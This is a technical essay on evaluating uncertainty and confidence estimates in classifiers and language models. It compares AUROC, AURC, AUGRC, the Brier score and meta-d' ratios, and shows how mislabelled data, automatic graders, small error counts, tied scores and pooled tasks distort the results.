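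Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, did the same thing to a real network. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 photographs. Then they constructed artificial versions of it by turning its least confident right answers into wrong ones, leaving every confidence as it was:

| Right answers made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR-Error |
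|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.434 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.728 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.916 |

At any confidence threshold, an altered version accepts the same photographs as the original and gets at least as many of them wrong, so it is never the better choice for filtering answers by confidence. Ding and colleagues conclude that AUROC and AUPR are fair only for comparing confidence scores on the same predictions, and that using them to compare scores on different predictions gives designers a reason to accept lower accuracy.

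Designers can do this unintentionally. Some confidence methods change the classifier itself, for instance by training it with a different loss function or by averaging over many runs with parts of the network switched off. Jaeger and colleagues point out that if such a method lowers accuracy, the new mistakes may be easy to detect, which raises the method's AUROC. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC exposes the problem, but readers still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

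In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues argue that areas under the curve can't be compared between models when the task is to predict each model's errors, because each model misclassifies different objects and so creates its own binary classification problem. They accept such comparisons in out-of-distribution detection, where the inputs that count as unusual are the same for every model.

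Ruling out all comparison seems too strict. An AUROC of 0.94 means the same for any model, namely that 94% of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, so we can compare it with another model's 0.98. But we can't attribute the difference to better confidence from the scores alone, since it may come entirely from which answers are wrong. This applies even to two models of equal accuracy, because they can make different mistakes.

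Ashukha and colleagues compared ensembles of ResNet50 networks on ImageNet by average log-likelihood (the log score with its sign reversed). Averaging predictions over altered copies of each photograph made the score worse at the default temperature but better after temperature scaling. They write that the Brier score is similarly sensitive to temperature. Comparing models' Brier scores without first recalibrating the models may therefore mostly show which one happened to have a suitable temperature after training.

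### The reply from 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, defended AUROC against criticism from Ding and colleagues. They tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03. The model with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. They argue that if AUROC favoured less accurate models in practice, these results should have shown it.

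They also object to the construction itself, because a real network that changed its prediction would hardly keep exactly the same confidence. This is true, but the artificial networks are meant to isolate a property of the metric, and they don't have to be realistic to do that.

Their remaining argument is that a higher AUROC may be a real improvement even when the model gets fewer answers right. If the model's least confident right answers keep turning into errors, eventually every error has lower confidence than every right answer. AUROC is then 1, and a user can accept all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

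A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily make a less accurate model more useful, as Ordering A shows. To raise its AUROC to 1, we would have to make every right answer with confidence below 0.85 wrong. This would leave two right answers, at 0.95 and 0.90, and an accuracy of 20%. A threshold of 0.90 accepts only these two answers both before and after the change, but the original model can also accept more answers at a modest risk of error if we lower the threshold.

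The correlation of 0.03 does answer one worry. Among classifiers that people actually built, picking the highest AUROC does not generally mean picking an inaccurate one. It says much less about any particular comparison, because the near-zero figure hides strong correlations of both signs within families of similar models:

| Family | Models tested | Rank correlation of AUROC with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
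| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, trained without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

Someone choosing among the XCiT models by AUROC would tend to pick a less accurate one. The data can't show whether the more accurate XCiT models have worse confidence or just fewer errors that are easy to detect. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that the effect Ding and colleagues describe is absent. More accurate networks might have both more informative confidence and harder remaining errors, and the two effects could roughly cancel.

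AUROC is a legitimate measure of how well a model's confidence predicts that model's errors, but it is a poor guide to which model to deploy. Both sides of this dispute sometimes confuse these two uses.

### AURC and its excess over the ideal

Ding and colleagues, and later Jaeger and colleagues, recommend AURC instead, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It averages the error rates on that curve over all coverages. For Ordering A:

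AURC = (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 2/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 10 ≈ 0.187

A lower AURC is better. Making the answer at 0.55 wrong raises AURC to 0.208. Turning a right answer into an error can only add errors to the accepted set, so it can never improve AURC. For the DenseNet versions, AURC correctly ranked the original (0.44%) ahead of the version with 300 extra errors (0.61%), which is worse by construction. Ding and colleagues prove that when two models have the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve everywhere exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve everywhere, so the choice between AUROC and AURC matters most when accuracy differs.

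AURC can get worse even when accuracy improves. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with and without CutMix, a method that pastes pieces of one training photograph into another. CutMix raised accuracy slightly but made AURC worse, so the poorer ranking of predictions by confidence outweighed the gain in accuracy.

Still, accuracy can dominate AURC. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who can skip trades should want the second model, since trades based on its confident predictions never lose money. Yet the first has the better AURC, 0.05 compared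 with about 0.23 for the second. (Galil and colleagues give 0.12 for the second, but integrating the curve gives 0.23.) AUROC is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second.

They found a milder version of this among real classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But no confidence threshold makes it more than 95% accurate on the photographs it accepts, whereas the transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half. Part of this gap can be fixed, because Cattelan and Silva raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUROC by changing its temperature.

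Excess AURC was meant to remove the effect of accuracy from AURC. It subtracts the AURC that the same answers would get under an ideal ranking, which ranks every error below every correct answer. For Ordering A the ideal is 0.065, so the excess is 0.122. Galil and colleagues show that the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, using two models with constant confidence. Neither can rank its answers at all, but the model that is right 20% of the time has an excess of 0.318, while the one that is right 80% of the time has an excess of 0.178.

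Ding and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that excess AURC ignores differences in accuracy just as AUROC does. In ordering A, making the answer at 0.55 wrong improves the excess from 0.122 to 0.095, which supports their criticism too. Both criticisms are correct, because excess AURC still varies with accuracy but doesn't reliably penalise additional errors.

### AUGRC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem with AURC to the quantity it averages, which is the error rate among accepted answers at each coverage. This rate is the right measure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. But when the system has accepted only a few answers, one mistake among them makes the rate very high, and AURC gives that rate as much weight as the rate at any other coverage.

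AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, instead averages the share of *all* cases that are both accepted and wrong. In Ordering A, the first mistake is one of three accepted answers, so the error rate among accepted answers rises to 33%. The generalised risk rises to 10%, because the mistake is one of ten cases overall.

AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC and accuracy, which we can derive by drawing answers at random. Averaging evenly over all coverages amounts to setting the threshold at the confidence of a randomly drawn answer. AUGRC is then the chance that a second randomly drawn answer is wrong and lies above that threshold. This can happen in two ways:

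- The threshold answer is right and the second answer is wrong. Such a draw has probability accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and the wrong answer has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − accuracy)². Either is equally likely to have the higher confidence, so half of these draws count.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² / 2

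For Ordering A this is 0.286 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.105. The second term is the score of a perfect ranking, which is above zero because the accepted predictions must include errors once coverage exceeds the model's accuracy.

Now compare a model with accuracy 0.90 and AUROC 0.85 with one that has accuracy 0.80 and AUROC 0.90:

| Accuracy | AUROC | Ranking term | Ideal term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
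| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 × 0.09 = 0.0135 | 0.005 | 0.0185 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.0160 | 0.020 | 0.0360 |

The second model's confidence predicts its own errors better, but the model lets through about twice as many errors, an average of 3.6% of all cases across all coverages, against 1.85% for the first model. Even with a perfect AUROC of 1, the second model's AUGRC would be 0.020, still worse than the first model's 0.0185.

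The formula also determines how much accuracy counts relative to ranking. Near the first model's values, one percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC as much as 2.4 points of AUROC. For a model that is 99% accurate with the same AUROC, a tenth of a point of accuracy improves it as much as about 1.6 points of AUROC. These weights are a choice, although Jaeger and colleagues praise AURC for weighting accuracy and ranking "meaningfully" without anyone having to choose the weights, and one could say the same of AUGRC. The weights come from treating every coverage from 0 to 100% as equally likely, while a real system usually runs at one coverage. Among very accurate models, differences in AUGRC will mostly be differences in accuracy, so anyone interested in the confidence scores will have to look at AUROC as well.

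Removing the effect of accuracy from AUGRC gives a rescaled AUROC. The prediction rejection ratio, which Malinin and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 ensemble, divides a confidence score's improvement over a random ranking by the improvement an ideal ranking would achieve. Ordering A has an AUGRC of 0.105, while a random ranking would have 0.15 and an ideal one 0.045, so the ratio is (0.15 − 0.105) / (0.15 − 0.045) = 0.43. The accuracy terms cancel, leaving 2 × AUROC − 1. Ding and colleagues' objection to AUROC therefore also applies to the ratio, even though it comes from a curve that counts every undetected error.

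### Five requirements and a test of 13 methods

Traub and colleagues list five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It should respond to both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. Improving either of these while the other stays fixed should always improve the score.
3. The effect of the ranking should be as easy to interpret as in AUROC, where it is proportional to the number of misordered pairs.
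4. It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
5. It should work with measures of error other than right or wrong, such as how badly a computer-drawn outline of a tumour overlaps with a doctor's.

AUGRC meets all five requirements. AUROC fails the first, second and fifth, though it is a little odd to fault a ranking measure for not measuring accuracy. AURC fails the second and third.

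Orderings A and B show the problem with AURC. They have equal accuracy and equal AUROC, and so the same AUGRC, 0.105. But AURC is 0.187 for A and 0.146 for B, because A has an error near the top. In an invented example with 20 answers from Traub and colleagues, the model with lower accuracy and lower AUROC gets the better AURC. This can happen because an error ranked first counts in the error rate at every coverage and makes up most or all of that rate at the smallest coverages. In a test with 10,000 answers, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

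Whether this is a flaw in AURC depends on the purpose. Someone who will accept only a few very confident answers has good reason to prefer B, and AURC gives B the better score, much as AUPR-Success does. The criticism is stronger when the confident "errors" may not be real errors. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a case where AURC gave the better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. A few very confident mistakes had a large effect on the scores, and the photographs involved turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

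Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence methods on six image data sets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The three best methods differed between the metrics on five of the six data sets. To check that this was not noise, they redrew each test set 500 times, and the rankings were stable under either metric. The experiment shows that the choice of metric affects which method ranks best. It can't show which ranking is right, and they rely on their requirements to decide that.

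Their objections to the Brier score rest on those requirements too. The score fails the fourth because it needs probabilities, and the second because worse calibration can outweigh an improvement in accuracy or ranking. These objections are reasonable for a system that only accepts or rejects answers, but they apply only if ranking is the sole purpose of confidence. Squeezing the confidences in Ordering A to between 0.95 and 0.995 worsens the Brier score but leaves AUGRC at 0.105. That change matters if a doctor is going to read "97%" on a screen and act on it.

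### How good is confidence, given the task performance?

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty when comparing how well two people judge their own answers, if one of them is also better at the task. The AUROC of confidence against correctness, which they call the type-2 AUROC, isn't enough on its own to show who judges better. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) likewise objects that, for language models, AUROC "conflates task performance with the quality of metacognitive monitoring".

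The standard remedy comes from signal detection theory. Suppose a person has to decide which of two stimuli, S1 or S2, was shown. Each presentation produces some internal value, which is higher on average for S2, and the person answers "S2" if the value exceeds a criterion. The theory assumes that the values for each stimulus follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means is called d' ("d-prime") and measures how well the person can tell the stimuli apart:

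d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of S2 presentations that the person calls S2, and the false alarm rate is the share of S1 presentations that the person calls S2. The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. A hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% give a d' of about 2.

An ideal observer would base confidence on the same internal value, and would be more confident the further it lies from the criterion. The type-2 AUROC then follows from d' alone. For an ideal observer with no bias towards either answer and a continuous confidence scale, the theory gives:

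| d' | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their information perfectly, yet their AUROCs differ widely. Grading AUROC on a fixed scale can therefore mislead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), which raised the type-2 AUROC of several models to about 0.75, describes values of 0.5 to 0.7 as low to marginal metacognitive ability, but an ideal observer would score in that range on a hard two-choice task.

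Here AUROC rises with accuracy, whereas in the experiment by Ding and colleagues it rose as accuracy fell. The directions differ because a clearer signal improves both the answers and the confidence, while turning the least confident answers into errors lowers accuracy and makes errors easier to find. No correction based on accuracy alone could therefore handle both cases.

Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing it by the real d' gives a ratio, often written M-ratio, that psychologists call metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information available for the decision, and 0.7 means that some of it was lost.

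Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They chose three tasks with exactly two possible answers, so that the theory would apply. The models judged whether a film-review snippet was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each model gave its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, over 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task. Some of the results:

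| Model and task | d' | Meta-d' / d' | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, film reviews | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, film reviews | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 seems to judge its own answers much better on film reviews than on the other tasks when measured by AUROC, but about equally well on all three when measured by the ratio. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d' across all nine combinations of model and task. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has the higher AUROC but Mistral has the higher ratio.

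Differences in d' may not explain all of this, because outside the film reviews the models used only part of the confidence scale. Mistral used two of its five points almost exclusively. The resulting ties lower AUROC, whereas meta-d' comes from a model of the ratings that allows for a coarse scale. When Servajean and Servajean compared the three models on the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly agreed, so the correction mattered mainly for comparisons between tasks.

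### Questions without two possible answers

The method has a basic problem with open-ended questions, which are most of the questions put to language models. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) studied four open models with seven to nine billion parameters across 224,000 trials of factual question answering, using average token probability as the measure of confidence. The first version of the paper used meta-d' and its ratio, but Cacioli later withdrew both.

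The ratio of meta-d' to d' needs a d' from the task itself, and d' describes a choice between two stimuli. A model asked to name a capital city faces no such choice. Researchers can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli, but then d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio is then close to 1 for any model, and any remaining differences reflect the shapes of the confidence distributions. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models by this ratio gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by one property of those shapes, the relative spread of confidence for right and wrong answers.

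*Rescaling confidence* (2026), which applies the ratio to verbalised confidence, illustrates the difficulty. It defines the hit rate for the task and the hit rate for confidence in the same way, as the share of correct answers with confidence above a threshold. The two false alarm rates also share a definition, so only the thresholds can differ.

Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory that needs no two-way choice:

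normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of the correctness labels, which is how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before seeing its confidence. I is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the earlier example, 100 answers at three levels of confidence had accuracies of 90%, 60% and 35%, and 70% overall. The entropy is 0.881 bits before we see the confidence and 0.713 bits on average afterwards, so confidence removes 0.169 of the 0.881 bits, or 19%. This fraction is the log score's equivalent of resolution divided by uncertainty for the Brier score. Like resolution, it ignores calibration, and it would be the same if the confidence score were reversed so that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence.

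Three of the four models show what the different measures reward. The AUGRC column comes from putting Cacioli's accuracy and AUROC figures into the formula:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Normalised information | Accuracy on the most confident half | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 74.0% | 0.174 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 82.8% | 0.127 |
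| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 80.1% | 0.126 |

The base Llama has the most informative confidence of the three models. Discarding the less confident half of its answers raises its accuracy by 26 percentage points, the largest gain, but its accuracy is still the lowest because it was so much lower to begin with. The tuned Llama and Gemma have almost the same AUGRC. The tuned Llama is less accurate than Gemma when the system accepts every answer, but more accurate when it accepts only the more confident half.

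Normalised information solves a conceptual problem with the ratio, but it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both data sets that Cacioli used. He acknowledges that AUROC would have supported the same conclusions.

The comparison between models depended much more on the marking. An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models always had more informative confidence. Cacioli then checked the automatic marking against human judgments and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it missed correct answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, Mistral-7B's confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence was weakened from −1 to −0.8 on one data set and disappeared on the other.

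The ratio can also be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked the tuned Llama model the same 3,000 trivia questions twice, once with its weights stored at 16 bits and once with them compressed to about five. Of the four subjects, the arts had the lowest ratio in the compressed model (0.61) and the highest at 16 bits (1.54). The published ratios for the two versions have a rank correlation of −0.2 across the subjects, although Cacioli reports zero. AUROC ranked the subjects in the same order both times.

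Cacioli blames the division by d', which compression changed by different amounts in different subjects. That can't be the whole explanation, because meta-d' for the arts also rose from 0.54 to 0.86, while AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. Every d' in the study was below 1, and dividing by a small, noisy number makes any ratio unstable. The questions were also open-ended, and Cacioli later argued that the ratio doesn't properly apply to such questions. Although four subjects are too few to establish that compression doesn't affect AUROC, these results make a ranking by meta-d'/d' hard to trust on this kind of task.

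## What in the test itself can distort the scores?

Cacioli's first ranking of the four language models was wrong partly because the grader rejected correct answers. Several other parts of a test can distort the scores without any change in the model or its confidence.

### Mislabelled test cases

If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and a classifier confidently answers "cat", the test counts the correct answer as a confident error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) cites several studies that found mistakes in the ImageNet validation labels, which researchers often treat as clean.

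Wrong correctness labels distort the scores of accurate models most. Suppose a model gets 9,800 of 10,000 cases right, and its confidence ranks all 200 errors below all the right answers. If 1% of the correctness labels flip at random, 98 right answers are recorded as errors and 2 errors as right answers. A third of the 296 recorded errors are then actually right answers. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.83 and AUPR-Error from 1 to about 0.69, while AUPR-Success falls only to 0.99. The Brier score rises by at most 0.01, but that is about half of the 0.0196 that a constant confidence of 0.98 would score.

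Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for random flips with probability p:

AUROC with flips = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

For this example it predicts 0.99, which is far too high, because the formula is exact only when half of the answers are right. The general version is

AUROC with flips − 0.5 = (AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − u − v)

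where u is the share of recorded errors that are really right, and v is the share of recorded right answers that are really wrong. Here u is 0.33 and v is almost zero.

The remedy is again to read the most confident errors one by one. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Traub and colleagues, four of a classifier's 446 errors caused all the peaks in the risk-coverage curve over the most confident 27% of predictions. Oberman and colleagues used maximum softmax probability to search for mislabelled images. But correcting only the confident errors will almost always raise the score, so a fair check also covers a sample of the confident right answers and applies the corrected labels to every method in the comparison.

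### Automatic graders

A program usually grades free-text answers as right or wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 used an automatic grader. Only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human judgments.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random grading errors from errors related to the confidence score. Random errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data the methods keep their order, but errors related to the confidence score can change that order.

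Answer length is the best-documented cause of related errors in the grading and the confidence score. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris." ROUGE-L, a common grader, measures word overlap. The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so the combined score is 0.29. Many papers use a threshold of 0.5 and would mark this answer wrong. If the confidence score is the product of the token probabilities, every extra token lowers it, so the long answer also gets low confidence. That low confidence then counts as a successful prediction of an error, although the answer was correct.

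Santilli and colleagues tried seven graders on eight confidence methods, with four models and four data sets. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive with the other methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Language-model judges also agreed best with human marks on 450 answers. Researchers can therefore easily check a grader by computing the AUROC for length alone, and should be suspicious of the grader if it is high. A language-model judge can have its own biases, though, and if the same model provides both the confidence and the marks, its marking errors may make its confidence look better than it is.

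Researchers can also make a method look better through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared each method's results under an average of several judges with those under the most favorable grader. Perplexity, a score based on average token probability, was among the three best methods 12.5% of the time under the average and 44% of the time under the favorable grader. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. They recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results, and found that using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, so they also recommend tasks with exact checks, such as code and mathematics.

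Ilia and Aziz argue that grading errors do the most harm to the best confidence methods. They had people mark four models' answers to 300 questions, ranked seven methods by AUROC on those marks, and then repeated the ranking with automatic graders. Under the worst graders, the method that ranked first on the human marks often came fourth to sixth. Part of this drop is probably regression to the mean. Each ranking used only 100 questions, so the top method's place was probably due partly to luck, and almost any change of labels would tend to lower it. They advise validating the grader on the confidence comparison itself, as well as on its agreement with people. This still seems sound, because a grader's accuracy only roughly predicted how well it ranked the methods.

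One way to correct for the judge's errors is to have people mark a sample of the answers too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. If those rates are 90% and 70%, a model that is 30% accurate will appear to be 48% accurate, and the correction converts the 48% back to 30%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using the same rates for two models can reverse their ranking if the judge's actual rates differ between them.

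This correction fixes accuracy and therefore the base values of AUPR. It would also fix AUROC, through u and v in the formula above, but only if the judge's mistakes were unrelated to confidence, and answer length can make them related.

### Too few errors

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) describes regrading 790 answers with a language model instead of a word-overlap rule. The share marked correct rose from 26% to 55%, and AUROC rose from 0.571 (95% interval 0.526 to 0.617) to 0.599 (0.563 to 0.634). The rise in AUROC may be due to chance, since each interval contains the other estimate, but the paper presents the results as confirmation that label quality matters.

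The problem is worse for accurate models. A model that is 99% accurate on 1,000 cases makes ten errors, and its AUROC depends almost entirely on how those ten rank by confidence. Suppose the shares of correct answers ranked above the errors are 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.87, 0.80 and 0.60. AUROC is their average, 0.90. Without the most confident error (the 0.60), it would be 0.93.

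In 1988 the statistician Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published a way to turn these shares into an interval. Their method also needs, for each right answer, the share of errors ranked below it. Then

standard error = √(variance of the errors' shares / number of errors + variance of the right answers' shares / number of right answers)

The first term is 0.0149/10, and the second is negligible because its divisor is 990. The standard error is therefore about 0.039, and the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.98. Adding thousands of right answers would hardly narrow the interval. A test ten times as large, with 100 errors spread in the same way, would narrow it to 0.88 to 0.92.

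The interval is unreliable when there are very few errors. For Ordering A, it runs from 0.25 to 1.17, although AUROC can't exceed 1. If all the errors rank below all the right answers, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width even though the AUROC is still uncertain.

A bootstrap gives intervals for AUPR and the Brier score as well. The researcher randomly resamples the test set, with replacement, to make a new one of the same size, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of errors either, and its AUROC interval also has zero width when the ranking is perfect.

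The Brier score depends on the number of errors as well as the model's confidence in them. A model that always states 0.99 confidence and makes ten errors in 1,000 answers scores 0.0099. It would score 0.0050 with five errors and 0.0148 with fifteen. Differences of this size between test samples are common.

When two confidence scores are tested on the same answers, the interval to report is the one for the difference in their performance. In a paired bootstrap, each resample contains the same cases for both scores, so an unusually hard batch affects both, and its effect on the difference largely cancels out. For AUROC, DeLong's method can also account for this pairing by including the correlation between the two estimates.

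Gogulapati drew 2,000 paired resamples of 10,000 test images, on which the classifier made 708 errors. Adding the distance signal lowered AUROC by 0.042, with an interval of 0.035 to 0.049. The AUROCs of entropy and maximum softmax probability differed by 0.0003, with an interval that included zero. That interval was less than 0.001 wide, whereas the interval for either AUROC alone would be roughly 0.02 wide. None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, because Gogulapati trained the network only once.

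A paired comparison of signals works only if the model's outputs stay fixed. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze a language model's recommendations before scoring eight uncertainty signals, so that every signal was tested on the same failures. The signals' ranking still changed when they ran the same 4,000 cases through a second model, which no interval calculated on the first model could have shown.

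Resampling should also keep related cases together. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, tested detectors of unusual events on 1.1 million frames from only 290 videos. They resampled whole videos because neighboring frames are nearly identical. Several questions about one passage, or several claims from one long answer, should also be resampled together.

### Coarse confidence and AUPR software

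Language models often repeat the same few confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
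| 0.9 | 68 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 8 |

Of the 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 544 are in the correct order, 144 are reversed and 912 are tied. With half credit for ties, AUROC is 0.625. But some programs process tied answers one at a time, in the order they appear in the file. Song and Lee show that this can move AUROC up or down by up to half the share of tied pairs, which is 0.285 here. The same confidences could therefore give an AUROC anywhere from 0.34 to 0.91, depending on the order of the file.

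Song and Lee found this fault in the evaluation code for UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos. When the models answered in words or numbers, ties left an average gap of 31 percentage points between the lowest and highest possible AUROC. Weighting each possible answer by its probability nearly eliminated the ties and shrank the gap to 0.2 points.

Ties affect AUPR more, because software packages also differ in how they join the points of the curve. Average precision uses only the precision measured at each threshold. Trapezoidal interpolation draws a straight line between neighboring points, and many programs start the first line at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. The two methods give nearly the same result when the points are close together. When ties leave only one or two points, the line passes through levels of precision that no threshold can reach.

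For the 100 answers above, the results for AUPR-Error are:

| | Average precision | Trapezoidal area |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels of confidence | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Trapezoidal interpolation ranks the constant confidence first, although a constant contains no information. Song and Lee found a similar reversal in real data. On a set of violent videos, a model's probability-weighted score had a higher average precision than its yes-or-no answers (70.3% versus 50.7%) but a smaller trapezoidal area (70.6% versus 74.1%).

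*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* reports that ten software tools gave six different AUPR values, ranging from 0.416 to 0.684, for the same classifier, which sorted blood cells into two groups. In a medical prediction contest, one of the 13 teams ranked first by AUPR with some tools and last with others. Most of the tools gave the same AUROC.

A similar discrepancy appears in error-detection research. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) reports both average precision and AUPR for each method. On CIFAR-10 the two mostly differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. But maximum softmax probability carried no information when used to detect inputs designed to fool the classifier, and it got an average precision of 50% and an AUPR of 25%. The trapezoidal rule gives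 25% if the curve starts at a precision of 0, and would have given 75% if it started at 1.

The safest practice is to process tied answers together, use average precision, and name the software, its version and the method. The method matters more than the version, because scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, offers both calculations. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't rank the answers.

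### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Mixing an easy task with a hard one can inflate AUROC as well as the Brier skill score. Suppose a model is always 0.9 confident on an easy task and 0.3 confident on a hard one:

| | Answers | Right | Confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Hard task | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 200 | 120 | | 0.81 |

Most of the pairs in the pooled test combine a right answer on the easy task with a wrong one on the hard task, and the model gives the right answer higher confidence in all of these. The pooled AUPR-Error is 0.66, against a base value of 0.40, and the pooled Brier skill score is 0.375, although it is zero on each task separately. Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the use. A system that receives both kinds of question can use the confidence to send the hard ones for review, but the confidence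 doesn't help a reviewer who handles only one task.

Pooling tasks can also hide good discrimination. Suppose right and wrong answers get confidence scores of 0.6 and 0.5 on the easy task, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the hard one. AUROC is 1 on each task but only 0.34 overall, because wrong answers on the hard task have higher confidence than right answers on the easy one.

Long answers raise the same issue. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 language models tasks such as multiplying matrices, in which a program can check every entry of the answer. Their "macro-AUROC" pools the entries from all the answers. Their "micro-AUROC" compares only entries within the same answer, so a model gets no credit for being less confident on harder problems. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "micro" often means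 pooled, so readers should check the definition.)

For many models, the micro-AUROC for single entries was between 0.45 and 0.7. Amit and colleagues call this barely better than guessing, which is too harsh for the top of the range. Still, these scores suggest that confidence would often be little help in finding the wrong entry in a particular matrix. An answer whose entries are all right or all wrong contributes no pairs to this measure, so the scores cover only answers that are partly correct.

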